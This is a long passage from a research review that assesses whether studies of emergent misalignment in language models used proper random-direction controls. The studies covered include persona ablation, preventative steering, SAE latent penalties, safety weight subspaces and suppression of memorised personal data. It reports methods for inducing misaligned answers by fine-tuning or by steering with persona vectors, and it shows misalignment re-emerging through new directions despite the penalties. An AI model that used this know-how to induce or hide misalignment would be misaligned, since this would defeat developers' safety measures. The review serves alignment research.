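Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) preceded both persona experiments. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

These ratios compare CAFT with ordinary fine-tuning, so the surviving share can't be calculated from them. For the tenfold reduction, the share would be 1 if projecting out random directions had no effect, and 0.44 if it halved the misalignment rate. The random arms in the two persona experiments make the first possibility more plausible, but those experiments used different directions and different models.

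*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) applies a similar method to models that learn a behaviour from training data warning against it. Setting four SAE latents to zero in the finished model left the behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning with the latents held at zero reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of programming ability. The paper concludes that the association is stored in the weights and that removing it requires training. But the successful condition also added training, which might have changed the behaviour by itself. Holding four random latents at zero during the same training would show whether the choice of latents mattered.

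### Subspaces that are powerful but not specific

A chosen subspace can outperform a random one because it strongly influences everything the model learns. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found evidence of this in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. Other researchers had proposed protecting a model's safety training by identifying the weight directions that the training changed most. Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether those directions were specific to safety.

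They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version and ranked the directions of the difference by size. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on maths problems, harmful answers or a mixture of both. After training, they projected the weight change onto the top-ranked directions, discarding the rest, and measured how the model behaved. They also tested removing those directions and keeping the rest. One control used directions picked at random from the same ranking, and another used directions from a random matrix.

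These controls are better matched than those in the persona experiments. At any given rank, the three kinds of subspace contained almost the same share of the fine-tuning update's squared size, so a difference in behaviour can't come from keeping or removing more of the update.

Keeping the top-ranked directions still preserved more of the effect of training than keeping random directions did. This held for both the improvement in maths after training on maths and the harmfulness after training on harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that updates along these directions have a large effect, whatever the model is being trained on.

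The pattern is less clear in their results for the mixed data (80% maths, 20% harmful). The table gives the results for keeping half of the directions, with the random-matrix control. Harm scores run from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Random half kept | Top half kept | Whole update kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Maths accuracy | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
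| | Harm score | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Maths accuracy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| | Harm score | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths accuracy | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| | Harm score | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.96 |

In the smallest model, the top half preserved more of both effects. In the 7B model, the top half preserved more harmfulness but no more accuracy, which could mean its directions are somewhat specific to harm. These differences are small, though, and the figures have no error estimates.

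In the removal test, removing the top-ranked directions reduced maths accuracy faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate in both cases. The top-ranked directions were therefore worse than random ones for filtering harm out of an update.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different weight changes. The change from harmful training overlapped more with the change from maths training than with the change from alignment training, although one might expect safety training and harmful training to change the same part of the model in opposite ways.

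These results don't contradict the persona experiments. Ponkshe and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests rather than emergent misalignment. They edited finished weight changes, using subspaces that came from everything alignment training had changed, whereas the persona projections acted on activations during training. Removing a few activation directions chosen to represent a persona could still have a specific effect.

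But the persona experiments have to rule out the same alternative explanation. Nadaf's measurements suggest it may apply to the weight constraint. By one measure, moving the weights along the shared subspace disturbed the model's predictions 6.9 times as much as moving them along a random subspace. Blocking such influential directions could affect many behaviours, including harmless ones.

One way to test whether a direction's effect is specific, rather than the direction being merely influential, is to compare the target and control arms on a second outcome. In Drake and Eberstadt's first run, the misalignment rate was 63% lower after persona deletion than after random deletion, while the rate of insecure code was only 23% lower. If the persona direction were merely influential, the two reductions should have been more alike. This is fairly good evidence of specificity, although the insecure-code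 comparison comes from only one seed.

Later papers disagree about what Ponkshe and colleagues' findings imply. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examines whether different datasets lead to the same "safety region" in the weights. It is also sceptical, and concludes that safety is unlikely to lie in a separable subspace. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful before it can refuse, so safety depends partly on ordinary comprehension.

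Others accept that safety and general ability overlap in the original weights or activations, but think that a different representation could separate them. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) rewrites the weights in new coordinates. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses an SAE, and assumes that activations are sums of meaningful directions plus noise. Under this assumption, it proves that an SAE can recover the safety-relevant subspace to any desired accuracy, while a direct search in the activations always leaves some error. The proof applies to real models only if they have this structure, so it can't replace a comparison with random SAE latents.

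*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) introduces GuardSpace, which uses a projector to restrict fine-tuning to weight changes meant to leave the model's response to harmful prompts intact. With the full method, the harmfulness score was 3.6% and accuracy on the new task was 28.0%. Without the projector, harmfulness rose to 52.0% while accuracy barely changed, at 28.6%. Because accuracy was so similar, the lower harmfulness is hard to attribute to weaker learning. However, this comparison doesn't include a random projector of the same size, so it doesn't show whether one would also have protected the model.

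### Matching the concept's size or its use

Some experiments use controls that resemble the real intervention more closely than removing an isotropic random direction does. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) fine-tunes ClinicalBERT, a model of medical text, while blocking selected SAE latents. Blocking latents related to artifacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of latents related to mortality made them worse. The improvement therefore doesn't come simply from adding an SAE or blocking that many latents.

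But we can't calculate a surviving share for the artifact latents from this comparison, because the mortality latents aren't a placebo and probably contain information that the model needs. The experiment doesn't test whether blocking latents unrelated to either concept might have improved the predictions a little.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used random controls matched by usage, though in a finished model. When steering pushes Llama-3.3-70B's answer off course, the model sometimes corrects itself by starting again. The researchers identified 26 SAE latents associated with this self-correction, and ablating them lowered its rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. They then ablated three sets of 26 random latents that were active about as often and as strongly. This gave a rate of 4.2%, so removing similarly active latents didn't reproduce the reduction.

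A similar control during training would show whether projecting out any four heavily used directions is enough to stop Nadaf's model from learning the bad advice.

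## Adding a direction or penalising features during fine-tuning, compared with random ones

Projecting out random directions barely changed misalignment, but adding a random vector during training can lower it. It fell by more than a third when Drake and Eberstadt did this while training a 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Without a random arm, researchers who steer a model during training could therefore credit the steered concept with a benefit that any vector would have produced.

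### Preventative steering lacks a placebo

Chen and colleagues tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the models on data that encourage evil, sycophancy or hallucination, and added the vector for the trait throughout training. They then switched the steering off, and a judge scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the models' answers showed the trait. The scores were lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. The models also kept more general knowledge than models that had developed the trait and had its vector subtracted after training.

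Ordinary fine-tuning and steering after training are useful comparisons, but neither is a placebo. No published test of preventative steering appears to include a random vector. The follow-up experiments from the Anthropic Fellows Program and the tests by Kaczér and colleagues, both described earlier, lack one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared preventative steering with their own method, but they didn't include a random vector either.

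The nearest substitute is the random arm in Drake and Eberstadt's medical experiment. They subtracted vectors rather than adding them, but a random vector is equally likely to point in either direction, so the same arm can serve as a placebo for both. On average, 19.2% of answers were misaligned without steering and 12.0% with a random vector. If preventative steering had lowered the rate to 5% in the same set-up, the surviving share (the part of the benefit beyond what a random vector achieves) would have been (12.0 − 5)/(19.2 − 5), or 0.49, so about half of the benefit would not have depended on the trait. Even if preventative steering had eliminated misalignment, the share would have been only 0.63.

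These figures may not apply to Chen and colleagues' experiments, which used smaller models and different data, but they show that the placebo effect can be too large to ignore.

### Steering away from the persona

In the medical experiment, Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the model on 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice. Throughout training, they subtracted the persona direction in the target arm and a random vector of the same length in the control arm. They switched the steering off before sampling 800 answers from each model. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B at the stronger of two settings, with the misaligned share of coherent prose in brackets.

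| Seed | No steering | Random vector | Away from the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.1% (29.5%) | 17.8% (24.1%) | 31.3% (45.1%) |
| 1 | 18.1% (23.7%) | 10.6% (12.5%) | 28.8% (40.7%) |
| 2 | 17.3% (23.5%) | 7.8% (9.3%) | 25.1% (35.6%) |
| Average | 19.2% (25.6%) | 12.0% (15.3%) | 28.4% (40.5%) |

In every seed, steering away from the persona raised misalignment and the random vector lowered it. This was also true in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering away from the persona had a larger effect. It raised the average rate from 24.2% without steering to 49.7%, while the three random runs gave between 15.5% and 19.4%. Some papers, including *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cite an earlier version of this result, a rise from 24% to 51% in a single seed. The current version has three seeds for each model.

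Doubling the strength raised misalignment from 37.8% to 51.2% in the first 7B seed. In the first 32B seed, misalignment was 33.5% at the weaker setting and 31.3% at the stronger one, so the effect had apparently stopped growing. The researchers didn't run the weaker setting with the other 32B seeds.

The direction matters, since one vector raised the rate and another of equal length lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt think the rate rose because training compensated for the subtraction, and they conclude that the persona helps cause the misalignment that bad medical advice produces.

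But the weights might compensate for the steering regardless of the training data. In the toy example, steering away from a trait leaves a surplus of it even after training on harmless data. The real model may also need some of the persona direction for ordinary text, since the direction helped it predict secure code.

Steering away from the persona while training on good medical advice would help separate these explanations. If the model became misaligned, compensation alone would be enough to cause misalignment, and the result would be little evidence of how bad advice normally causes it. If the model stayed aligned, the case for the persona's role would be stronger. A random vector can't separate the explanations, because there is no particular reason to expect a surplus of a random direction to cause misalignment. It may also disturb the model less than the persona vector does, leaving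 less to compensate for.

Drake and Eberstadt warn that removing the persona can backfire with openly harmful data, but the two experiments behind this warning differ in method as well as data. With insecure code they deleted the direction while training a LoRA, and with medical advice they subtracted a fixed vector during full fine-tuning. Subtracting the vector while training a LoRA on insecure code would show whether the data make the difference.

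### Why a random vector might help

The random vector lowered misalignment at 32B by about a fifth in the first seed, two-fifths in the second and more than half in the third. The misalignment rate also fell among coherent prose answers, so garbled text doesn't explain the drop. The figures in the table imply that the models trained with a random vector gave coherent prose answers 74%, 85% and 84% of the time, compared with about 75% without steering.

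The random vector may have interfered with learning, so the model learned less of the bad advice. Measuring how often each model gives bad medical advice would test this. Or the model may have learned to give bad advice partly in response to the vector, which was present in every training example but absent from the test. In that case, misalignment should rise again when researchers leave the vector on during the test. Inoculation could work in a similar way, with a note in the prompt taking the place of the vector.

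Drake and Eberstadt's runs on insecure code suggest that a random vector doesn't simply block learning, because the model kept most of the insecure coding but lost much of the habit of answering everything in code. After full fine-tuning without steering, the model answered most questions in code, and coherent prose made up 10.9%, 10.0% and 23.8% of answers in the three seeds. With a random vector, the shares were 50.4%, 43.6% and 40.4%. When the model wrote coherent code, it was insecure almost as often with the random vector (14.0% to 21.0% of the time) as without steering (16.6% to 22.8%).

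The estimated effect of the persona in the medical experiment also depends on the baseline. At 32B, steering away from the persona added 9.2 percentage points of misalignment compared with no steering, and 16.4 compared with random steering. If both vectors had the same generic effect on training, the larger figure is the better estimate of the persona's own contribution. That assumption is uncertain, partly because the random runs varied so much, from 7.8% to 17.8%.

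### Steering toward the persona on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt also steered toward the persona while fully fine-tuning the 32B model on insecure code. Misalignment averaged 0.50% both with this steering and with none, and 0.58% with a random vector. Each figure comes from 2,400 answers over three seeds. The data rule out an increase of more than about 0.35 percentage points from steering toward the persona.

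Drake and Eberstadt present this experiment as a test of whether adding the direction during training can make the model misaligned. They conclude that it can't, although adding the same kind of direction to a finished model can. The experiment doesn't test preventative steering, because full fine-tuning on insecure code causes almost no misalignment to prevent.

Preventative steering assumes that supplying a trait during training makes the model learn less of it. If that is true, steering toward the persona should never install it, whatever role the direction plays in ordinary fine-tuning, so the null result is weaker evidence about that role. The steering also seems to have slightly weakened the narrow skill of writing insecure code. With persona steering, 15.9% of coherent code was insecure, compared with 19.5% without it, and most of the drop came from one seed.

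The same runs show how an analysis without a placebo could go wrong. The rates within coherent prose imply these totals over the three seeds:

| Condition | Misaligned answers | Coherent prose answers (approximate) | Misaligned share of coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12 | 357 | 3.4% |
| Toward the persona | 12 | 910 | 1.3% |
| Random vector | 14 | 1,075 | 1.3% |

Among coherent prose answers, the misalignment rate was about 60% lower with persona steering than with no steering. The rate fell because the model gave more prose answers, while the number of misaligned answers stayed the same. A random vector also made the model give more prose answers, so the share of the reduction that survives the random control is about zero.

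### Penalising chosen and random SAE latents

BLOCK-EM, the method of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, penalises 20 SAE latents when training moves them in the direction associated with misalignment, rather than adding a vector. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice and tested it on 29 prompts that they had not used to choose the latents. Two judge models graded the severity of each answer from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. Their misalignment rates are therefore not comparable with Drake and Eberstadt's.

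Without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned. At a penalty strength (λ) of 1,000, the rate was 21%. At 100,000 it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one worked better, lowering misalignment from 38% to 3% with little added incoherence.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also applied the same 20 latents, chosen using financial advice, to training in six domains, including bad legal and career advice. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average. The models' tendency to give the bad advice they were trained on fell by only about 4% in relative terms, so weaker learning explains little of the drop in misalignment. With 42 latents, this tendency increased while misalignment fell by at least 95%. They report the increase as 40% in one place and 25% in another.

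To find out whether the choice of latents mattered, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the financial experiment with several substitutes:

| Penalised latents | Reduction in misalignment | Alternative explanation for the result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen by the full procedure | Largest | – |
| 20 that shifted most during misaligned training | Partial | Some may also be in the chosen set |
| 20 drawn at random from about 131,000 | None | The penalty may have been almost inactive |
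| The chosen 20 with shuffled signs | Much weaker than with correct signs | Fewer penalties may have been active |

The paper plots these comparisons without stating the rates, so we can only roughly estimate the share of the benefit that remains after subtracting each control's effect. That share is about 1 for the random latents, which had no effect, and lower for the most-shifted latents, which produced some of the benefit without any steering tests.

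All of these controls used one model and one type of training data. The researchers repeated the main experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with its own SAE, and again found large reductions. It is unknown whether random latents would also have had no effect in those models.

### Did the random latents exert any pressure?

Adding a random vector always changes the activations, but penalising random latents has almost no effect if training barely changes them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu don't report how large the penalty was for their random latents.

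The penalty on the randomly chosen latents was probably small. The selection procedure started with the 500 latents that had moved most in the misaligned model, and a random draw of 20 from about 131,000 has only a 7% chance of including any of them. Most SAE latents are also inactive on most text, and a latent that is never active on the training answers receives no penalty.

A higher λ can only partly compensate for random latents moving less than chosen ones in the penalised direction. The pull on a latent is proportional to λ times its excess, the distance it has moved in that direction. A random latent with a hundredth of a chosen latent's excess is therefore pulled about as hard at λ = 100,000 as the chosen latent is at λ = 1,000. A latent with zero excess is not pulled at any λ.

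Researchers could build the matched control described earlier by computing the penalty during an ordinary training run without adding it to the loss, then randomly selecting latents that change about as much as the chosen ones. If penalising those latents left misalignment unchanged, the case for the chosen set would be much stronger.

Drake and Eberstadt applied a generic penalty to any change in the weights while fully fine-tuning a model on insecure code, to see whether smaller changes would make it misaligned. Misalignment stayed near zero, at 0.12% without the penalty and 0.62% at an intermediate strength. But the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, so the penalty had clearly affected what the model learned, which makes the null result for misalignment informative. BLOCK-EM's random arm needs similar evidence that its penalty had an effect.

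The most-shifted latents are a better control for the pressure the penalty exerts. On the prompts used for selection, they had moved at least as far as the chosen latents, so they probably incurred a substantial penalty, yet penalising them reduced misalignment less. This suggests that the steering tests identified more relevant latents. The comparison isn't exact, because the penalty applies to the training answers, where the latents may move by different amounts.

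Shuffling the signs has a similar problem to drawing latents at random. When training raises a latent but the shuffled sign penalises only decreases, the penalty is zero. If about half of the 20 latents keep their correct signs, the shuffled arm resembles a penalty on ten latents. In a separate test of set size, misalignment dropped sharply only at about 13 latents. The weaker result may therefore come from having fewer active penalties, as well as from penalising the wrong kind of movement.

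A KL penalty is a partial control, because it clearly constrains training without using any information about which latents matter. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than the KL penalty did at similar levels of narrow bad advice, so BLOCK-EM's advantage doesn't come only from constraining training. The comparison doesn't show that the particular latents it targets are needed, because the KL penalty constrains the model's predictions, whereas BLOCK-EM constrains its activations at one layer.

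### Misalignment returns with longer training

The results above come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. After two passes at λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the chosen latents had not become active again.

The researchers considered three explanations. Training might have changed what the SAE's latents represent, the layers after the penalty might have learned to produce misalignment by themselves, or the earlier layers might have learned to encode it in other directions.

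They found little evidence that the latents' meaning had changed. After extended training, the SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which suggests that it continued to fit the model. But good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each latent still has the same effect on behaviour.

Training the later layers wasn't necessary either, because misalignment also returned when the researchers froze them. In another test, they replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activations at each generated token with those of the original model. None of the answers were then misaligned or incoherent, and 2% were refusals. The later layers evidently couldn't produce misalignment without something that training had changed at or before layer 20. But this replacement removes everything that training changed in those activations, so it can't identify which directions carried the misalignment.

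The remaining explanation, that misalignment returns by a different route through the same layer, has more direct support. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the model in which misalignment had returned and found 20 new latents that could influence misalignment when steered. They scored each latent by adding the misalignment it can induce to the misalignment it can repair. The new latents averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set. Penalising a combined set of 100 latents kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training.

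This last comparison changes both the number of latents and their source. In the shorter experiments, penalising larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, and the source made little difference between sets of the same size. Penalising 100 latents found without the second search would show whether the new latents caused the improvement.

Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they penalised movement along a trait direction. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model came to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf's own projection held up better after a second pass through the data, but that model had also lost the narrow behaviour it was trained to produce.

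Misalignment returned while the chosen latents stayed suppressed, so they aren't necessary for it. The comparison with random latents can therefore show only that the chosen latents affect how misalignment first develops in training, and that penalising them delays or weakens it.

### A scrambled prompt as a placebo

Interventions on the training text can have placebos too, such as the scrambled inoculation note described earlier. Nadaf compared it with the real note only at the first training step, using the margin between misaligned and aligned answers. The push toward misalignment is

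R = ∇M · u, where u = −sign(∇L)

Here ∇M is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the training loss, and u is approximately the direction of Adam's first step. A positive R means this step makes misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones.

The real note lowered R by 1.48 million more than the scrambled note (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.73 million). These numbers are large only because u has an entry of 1 or −1 for each of roughly ten billion weights. The scrambled note had about a tenth of the real note's effect, so the surviving share is about 0.9. A version of the measure that ignores gradient size showed the same pattern, so the note seems to change the direction of learning rather than just weaken it.

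That is good evidence that the note's content matters at the first step, but Nadaf's other results show why the effect at the first step may not predict the trained model's behaviour. He also compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material, a similar reframing. The first step on the plain code pushed harder toward misalignment, by 1.30 million. After 375 steps, however, the order had, if anything, reversed. Models trained on the plain code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version.

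The first step also pushes toward misalignment on harmless data. The push, measured as a cosine to remove differences in scale, was 0.024 for ordinary chat and 0.019 for insecure code. So only differences between closely matched texts are informative, and full training runs need to confirm even those.

Drake and Eberstadt's inoculation experiment would be a good one for testing the scrambled note. Their three inoculated models gave no misaligned answers out of 2,400, compared with about 5% without inoculation, so even a partial placebo effect would be easy to detect. If a scrambled note reduced insecure coding as much as the real one but didn't lower misalignment, then inoculation's effect on misalignment could not be explained by the models learning the code less well.

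## Steering and ablation after training, compared with random directions

Before researchers train a model to use or avoid a feature, they usually test the feature on a finished model. Wang and colleagues chose their ten persona latents by steering, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu used steering to cut 500 candidates to 20 before penalised training began. These tests only require sampling answers, whereas testing a latent in training takes a whole new run. But if random directions would pass the same test, both the choice of feature and the training built on it are arbitrary.

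Some tests add a direction to see whether it can produce a behaviour, while others remove or subtract one to see whether the behaviour depends on it. A random disturbance is unlikely to make a model recommend crimes in fluent prose, but it can easily disrupt its recall of a phone number. Controls therefore matter more in tests that look for a reduction in a behaviour.

### Suppressing memorised personal data

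Lee and colleagues report the clearest failure, in a study of attempts to stop models from repeating memorised personal data. Researchers find SAE latents that respond to personal data, suppress them, and measure how far the probability of the true value falls. One such method, PrivacyScalpel, reportedly cut email address leakage from 5.15% to zero while preserving over 99.4% of the model's performance. Lee and colleagues object that its evaluation can't show whether the choice of latents mattered.

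They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on invented medical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They then trained SAEs at three layers of each model, about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. This gave 36 cases, one for each combination of model, layer and the four types of personal data. In each case, they took the latents most active near the personal data and chose the one that, when suppressed, most reduced the log-probability of the true value for ten patients. They tested that latent on 50 other patients, using nine prompt formats.

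Suppressing a latent meant subtracting twice its contribution to the residual stream, which reverses the contribution without changing its size. By the usual standard, a latent works if the log-probability falls. Lee and colleagues required an average fall of at least 0.3 per token, which lowers the probability of a typical token by about a quarter. Seventeen of the 36 latents met this threshold.

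They then added two requirements. The first was about rank, because a token can become less probable and still be the model's first choice, in which case the model still leaks it. They took the base-2 logarithm of each token's rank among the model's candidates and summed these over the whole value. The sum had to rise by at least 1, which a single token dropping from first place to second would achieve.

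The chosen latent's effect also had to be at least five times that of random directions on both log-probability and rank. The random directions were matched to the real intervention token by token, as described earlier. Only the latent for names at layer 16 of Llama met every requirement.

Of the 17 latents that passed on log-probability, the rank requirement eliminated three, and the comparison with random directions eliminated 13 of the remaining 14. A factor of five is demanding, but only three latents would have passed with a factor of two. In eight of the 17 cases, the random direction lowered the log-probability more than the chosen latent did.

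### Losing to other latents from the same SAE

An isotropic random direction might be an unfair control because it pushes activations to values that normal text never produces, which Lee and colleagues worried would make it unusually disruptive. For names in four of the model-layer combinations, they therefore added the dictionary-aligned control, which uses the directions of 20 other latents from the same SAE.

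| Names | Chosen latent | Isotropic control | Average of 20 other latents | Other latents with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

The figures are average changes in log-probability per token. In all four cases, the other latents were more disruptive on average than the isotropic directions, so the isotropic control was too lenient. This agrees with Lee and Heimersheim's results in GPT-2.

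In Gemma, the chosen latent made each token of the name about 16 times less probable, while the isotropic direction made it about 1,800 times less probable. All 20 of the other latents tested at this layer also reduced its probability more than the chosen one did.

The Llama layer 8 case is more worrying for anyone relying on isotropic controls. The chosen latent's average effect was larger than the isotropic control's in all nine prompt formats. Its surviving share was 0.57 against that control, but −0.44 against the average of the other latents. Testing more prompts wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it appeared only with a different control.

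To test general ability, Lee and colleagues gave three of these models 200 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, with the intervention switched on. On MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 23.5%, about what guessing would achieve, and Gemma's fell from 60.5% to 34.5%. Names became less probable in Qwen and Gemma at least partly because the models had become worse at predicting text in general. Llama with its layer 16 latent suppressed lost no accuracy on any benchmark.

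That successful latent shows that the criteria can be met. Its effect was about 2,000 times the isotropic control's, but mainly because the control's effect was close to zero. A more informative result is that none of the 20 other latents had a comparable effect.

In three of the nine combinations of model and layer, the selection procedure chose the same latent for names, IDs, phone numbers and email addresses, so that latent can't be specific to any one of them. Suppressing it still affected names most, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that it isn't a general marker of personal data either. In Gemma, however, random directions also affected names most, so part of the difference may reflect how easily each type of data is disrupted.

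### A second test that was hard to pass

These experiments used the same measure to choose the latents and to judge them, although on different patients. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues ran a second study with 180 latents, five for each of the 36 cases, chosen because they were often active just before the personal data. They measured how strongly the model preferred the true value to a substitute, set the latent to zero at the token just before the true value, and measured the preference again. This is a form of causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through one component. As a control, they removed a random direction of matched size instead.

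A latent counted as indistinguishable from random if the remaining preference was between half and twice what remained under the control. Of the 150 latents in cases where the model had a measurable preference, 146 (97.3%) were indistinguishable.

The study shows that very few of these latents individually carry much of the memorised information, but it doesn't show that they do no more than random directions. For email addresses in Llama, the random control barely changed the preference, from 3.560 to 3.559, so a latent had to remove about half of the preference on its own to count as distinguishable. For email addresses in Gemma, zeroing a latent removed about 3% of the preference on average, compared with about 0.2% for the control. Under the study's criterion, these effects count as indistinguishable despite the large relative difference.

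All four exceptions were latents for names in Gemma. Zeroing a latent in that group removed a third of the preference on average, while the control slightly increased it. In all 36 cases, choosing by activity picked a different latent than choosing by log-probability.

### Persona latents that beat random ones

Latents associated with a bad persona have done much better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on harmful and harmless versions of the same kinds of advice. For each kind of advice, they compared SAE activity in the resulting models and listed the 200 latents that had risen most in the misaligned version and the 200 that had fallen most. Most had nothing obvious to do with misalignment, so they read descriptions of what each latent responds to and selected about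 30 per model, including ones for manipulation, mockery and uncensored characters.

They steered the well-behaved models along these latents at several strengths and recorded the highest misalignment rate each one produced while no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. About a fifth of the latents produced misalignment. The strongest one, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model on bad advice.

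The control was steering along 50 latents per model, drawn at random from the same lists of 200. The selected latents produced average misalignment rates of 4.63% in Gemma 2 9B, 2.22% in Llama and 3.28% in Qwen, while the random ones produced 0.06%, 0.06% and 0.20%. If the rate without steering is taken as zero, subtracting the random-latent rate leaves between 94% and 99% of the effect.

This control is stricter than an isotropic random direction, because the random latents came from the same SAE and had also changed a lot during misaligned training. The size of that change didn't predict how well steering with a latent worked, so reading the descriptions added information that the ranking lacked. The steering tests apparently did the same for Ustaomeroglu and Qu.

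The comparison slightly favours the selected latents, because Vetter and colleagues tried extra steering strengths on the promising ones. But a few extra attempts should matter little, since random latents produced almost no misalignment at any strength and the best selected latent in Gemma 2 reached 35%. The lack of a reported random baseline for Gemma 3, which had the most striking result, is a bigger problem.

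They also tried to repair misaligned models by steering away from the harmful latents or toward latents that misaligned training had suppressed. Strengthening a Llama latent for statements about being an assistant cut misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67% in the model trained on bad medical advice. They report no random-direction control for these repairs, although such a control matters more for repairs than for the induction tests. In Drake and Eberstadt's training runs, a random vector lowered misalignment by more than a third, so random vectors can reduce misalignment, at least when they are present during training.

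### Transplanting a direction into another model

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether their persona direction could cause misalignment in a model that had never had the training that produced it. They took the direction from a misaligned version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and added it to the base model, which had received no instruction training. They also took a direction from a misaligned base model and added it to an instruction-tuned model trained on secure code. They call this a transplant.

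Across three training seeds, the transplant made 2.83% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. These figures exclude a fourth seed because its source model gave only one misaligned answer in 251, too few to compute a direction. The table gives the larger runs from the original seed, along with several other directions added to the base model.

| Direction and recipient | Nothing added | Random direction | Chosen direction | Surviving share |
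|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona from instruct model, into base model | 0.55% | 0.90% | 3.55% | 0.88 |
| Persona from base model, into secure-code model | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3.35% | 1.03 |
| "Evil" persona vector, into base model | 0.25% | 0.88% | 3.88% | 0.83 |
| Bad medical advice, into base model | 0.25% | 1.00% | 2.00% | 0.57 |
| Risky financial advice, into base model | 0.25% | 0.75% | 1.88% | 0.69 |
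| Extreme-sports advice, into base model | 0.25% | 0.75% | 2.12% | 0.73 |

The "evil" vector is the one described earlier, built without any misaligned model. The last three directions come from the text of training datasets. Drake and Eberstadt computed the medical advice direction, for example, by subtracting the average activations over good advice from those over bad advice.

None of the three dataset directions beat its own random direction at raising misalignment under the test that the researchers had fixed in advance. Without a random arm, the dataset directions would have looked successful. The medical one raised the number of misaligned answers from 2 in 800 to 16, but a random direction raised it to 8. On twenty other questions, the rate was 3.75% without treatment and stayed between 3.5% and 4.0% with every dataset and random direction.

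The persona directions also had a larger effect than random directions on those twenty questions. The transplanted direction gave 6.3%, against 3.4% for a random one, and the "evil" vector gave 7.5%, against 2.6%. The new questions were a useful check because Drake and Eberstadt had computed the transplanted direction from answers to the eight standard questions, so it might have captured something peculiar to those. The transplant's effect was smaller on the new questions, where it gave less than twice the untreated rate, compared with about six times on the standard ones.

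A direction's effect also depends on the model it is applied to. In the unmodified instruct model, the "evil" vector made 11.5% of answers to the standard questions misaligned, while the transplanted direction, scaled to the same length, produced no misaligned answers in 800. If the researchers had tested only on that model, they would have rejected a direction that works elsewhere. They suggest, but have not tested, that the direction contains parts specific to the fine-tuned model it came from.

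*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports much larger effects from adding its persona subspace to an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. As the steering strength increased, misalignment rose from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, with at least 98% of answers coherent. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment at any of these strengths. As noted earlier, a persona vector can disturb the model far more than a random one of equal length, but disturbance alone is unlikely to produce coherent misaligned answers. This difference therefore matters less here than in a removal test.

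### Removing a direction from a finished model

In ablation tests, removing a chosen direction has also had more effect than removing a random one. Drake and Eberstadt tested a 32B model they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, because their insecure-code version had almost no misalignment to remove. Projecting out the model's own persona direction at the most effective band of layers lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Projecting out a random direction left the rate near 22%.

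Projecting out the persona direction extracted from the insecure-code model didn't reduce misalignment. This direction is a better control than a random one because it comes from the same procedure and represents a similar concept. The reduction therefore depended on using the model's own persona direction.

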